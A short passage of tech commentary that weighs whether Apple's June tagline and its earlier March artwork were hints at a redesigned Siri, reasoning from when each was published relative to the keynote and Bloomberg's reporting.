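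The press may well have been right that the June tagline referred to Siri. Apple published it a week before showing Siri AI and releasing the first beta, when the people running the campaign almost certainly knew what the new Siri looked like. For the word "glow" to match the design by accident, they would have had to overlook Apple's main announcement. It is less certain that Apple had Siri in mind for the March artwork, which it published eleven weeks before the keynote, while Bloomberg was still describing the Island design as one of the options in testing.
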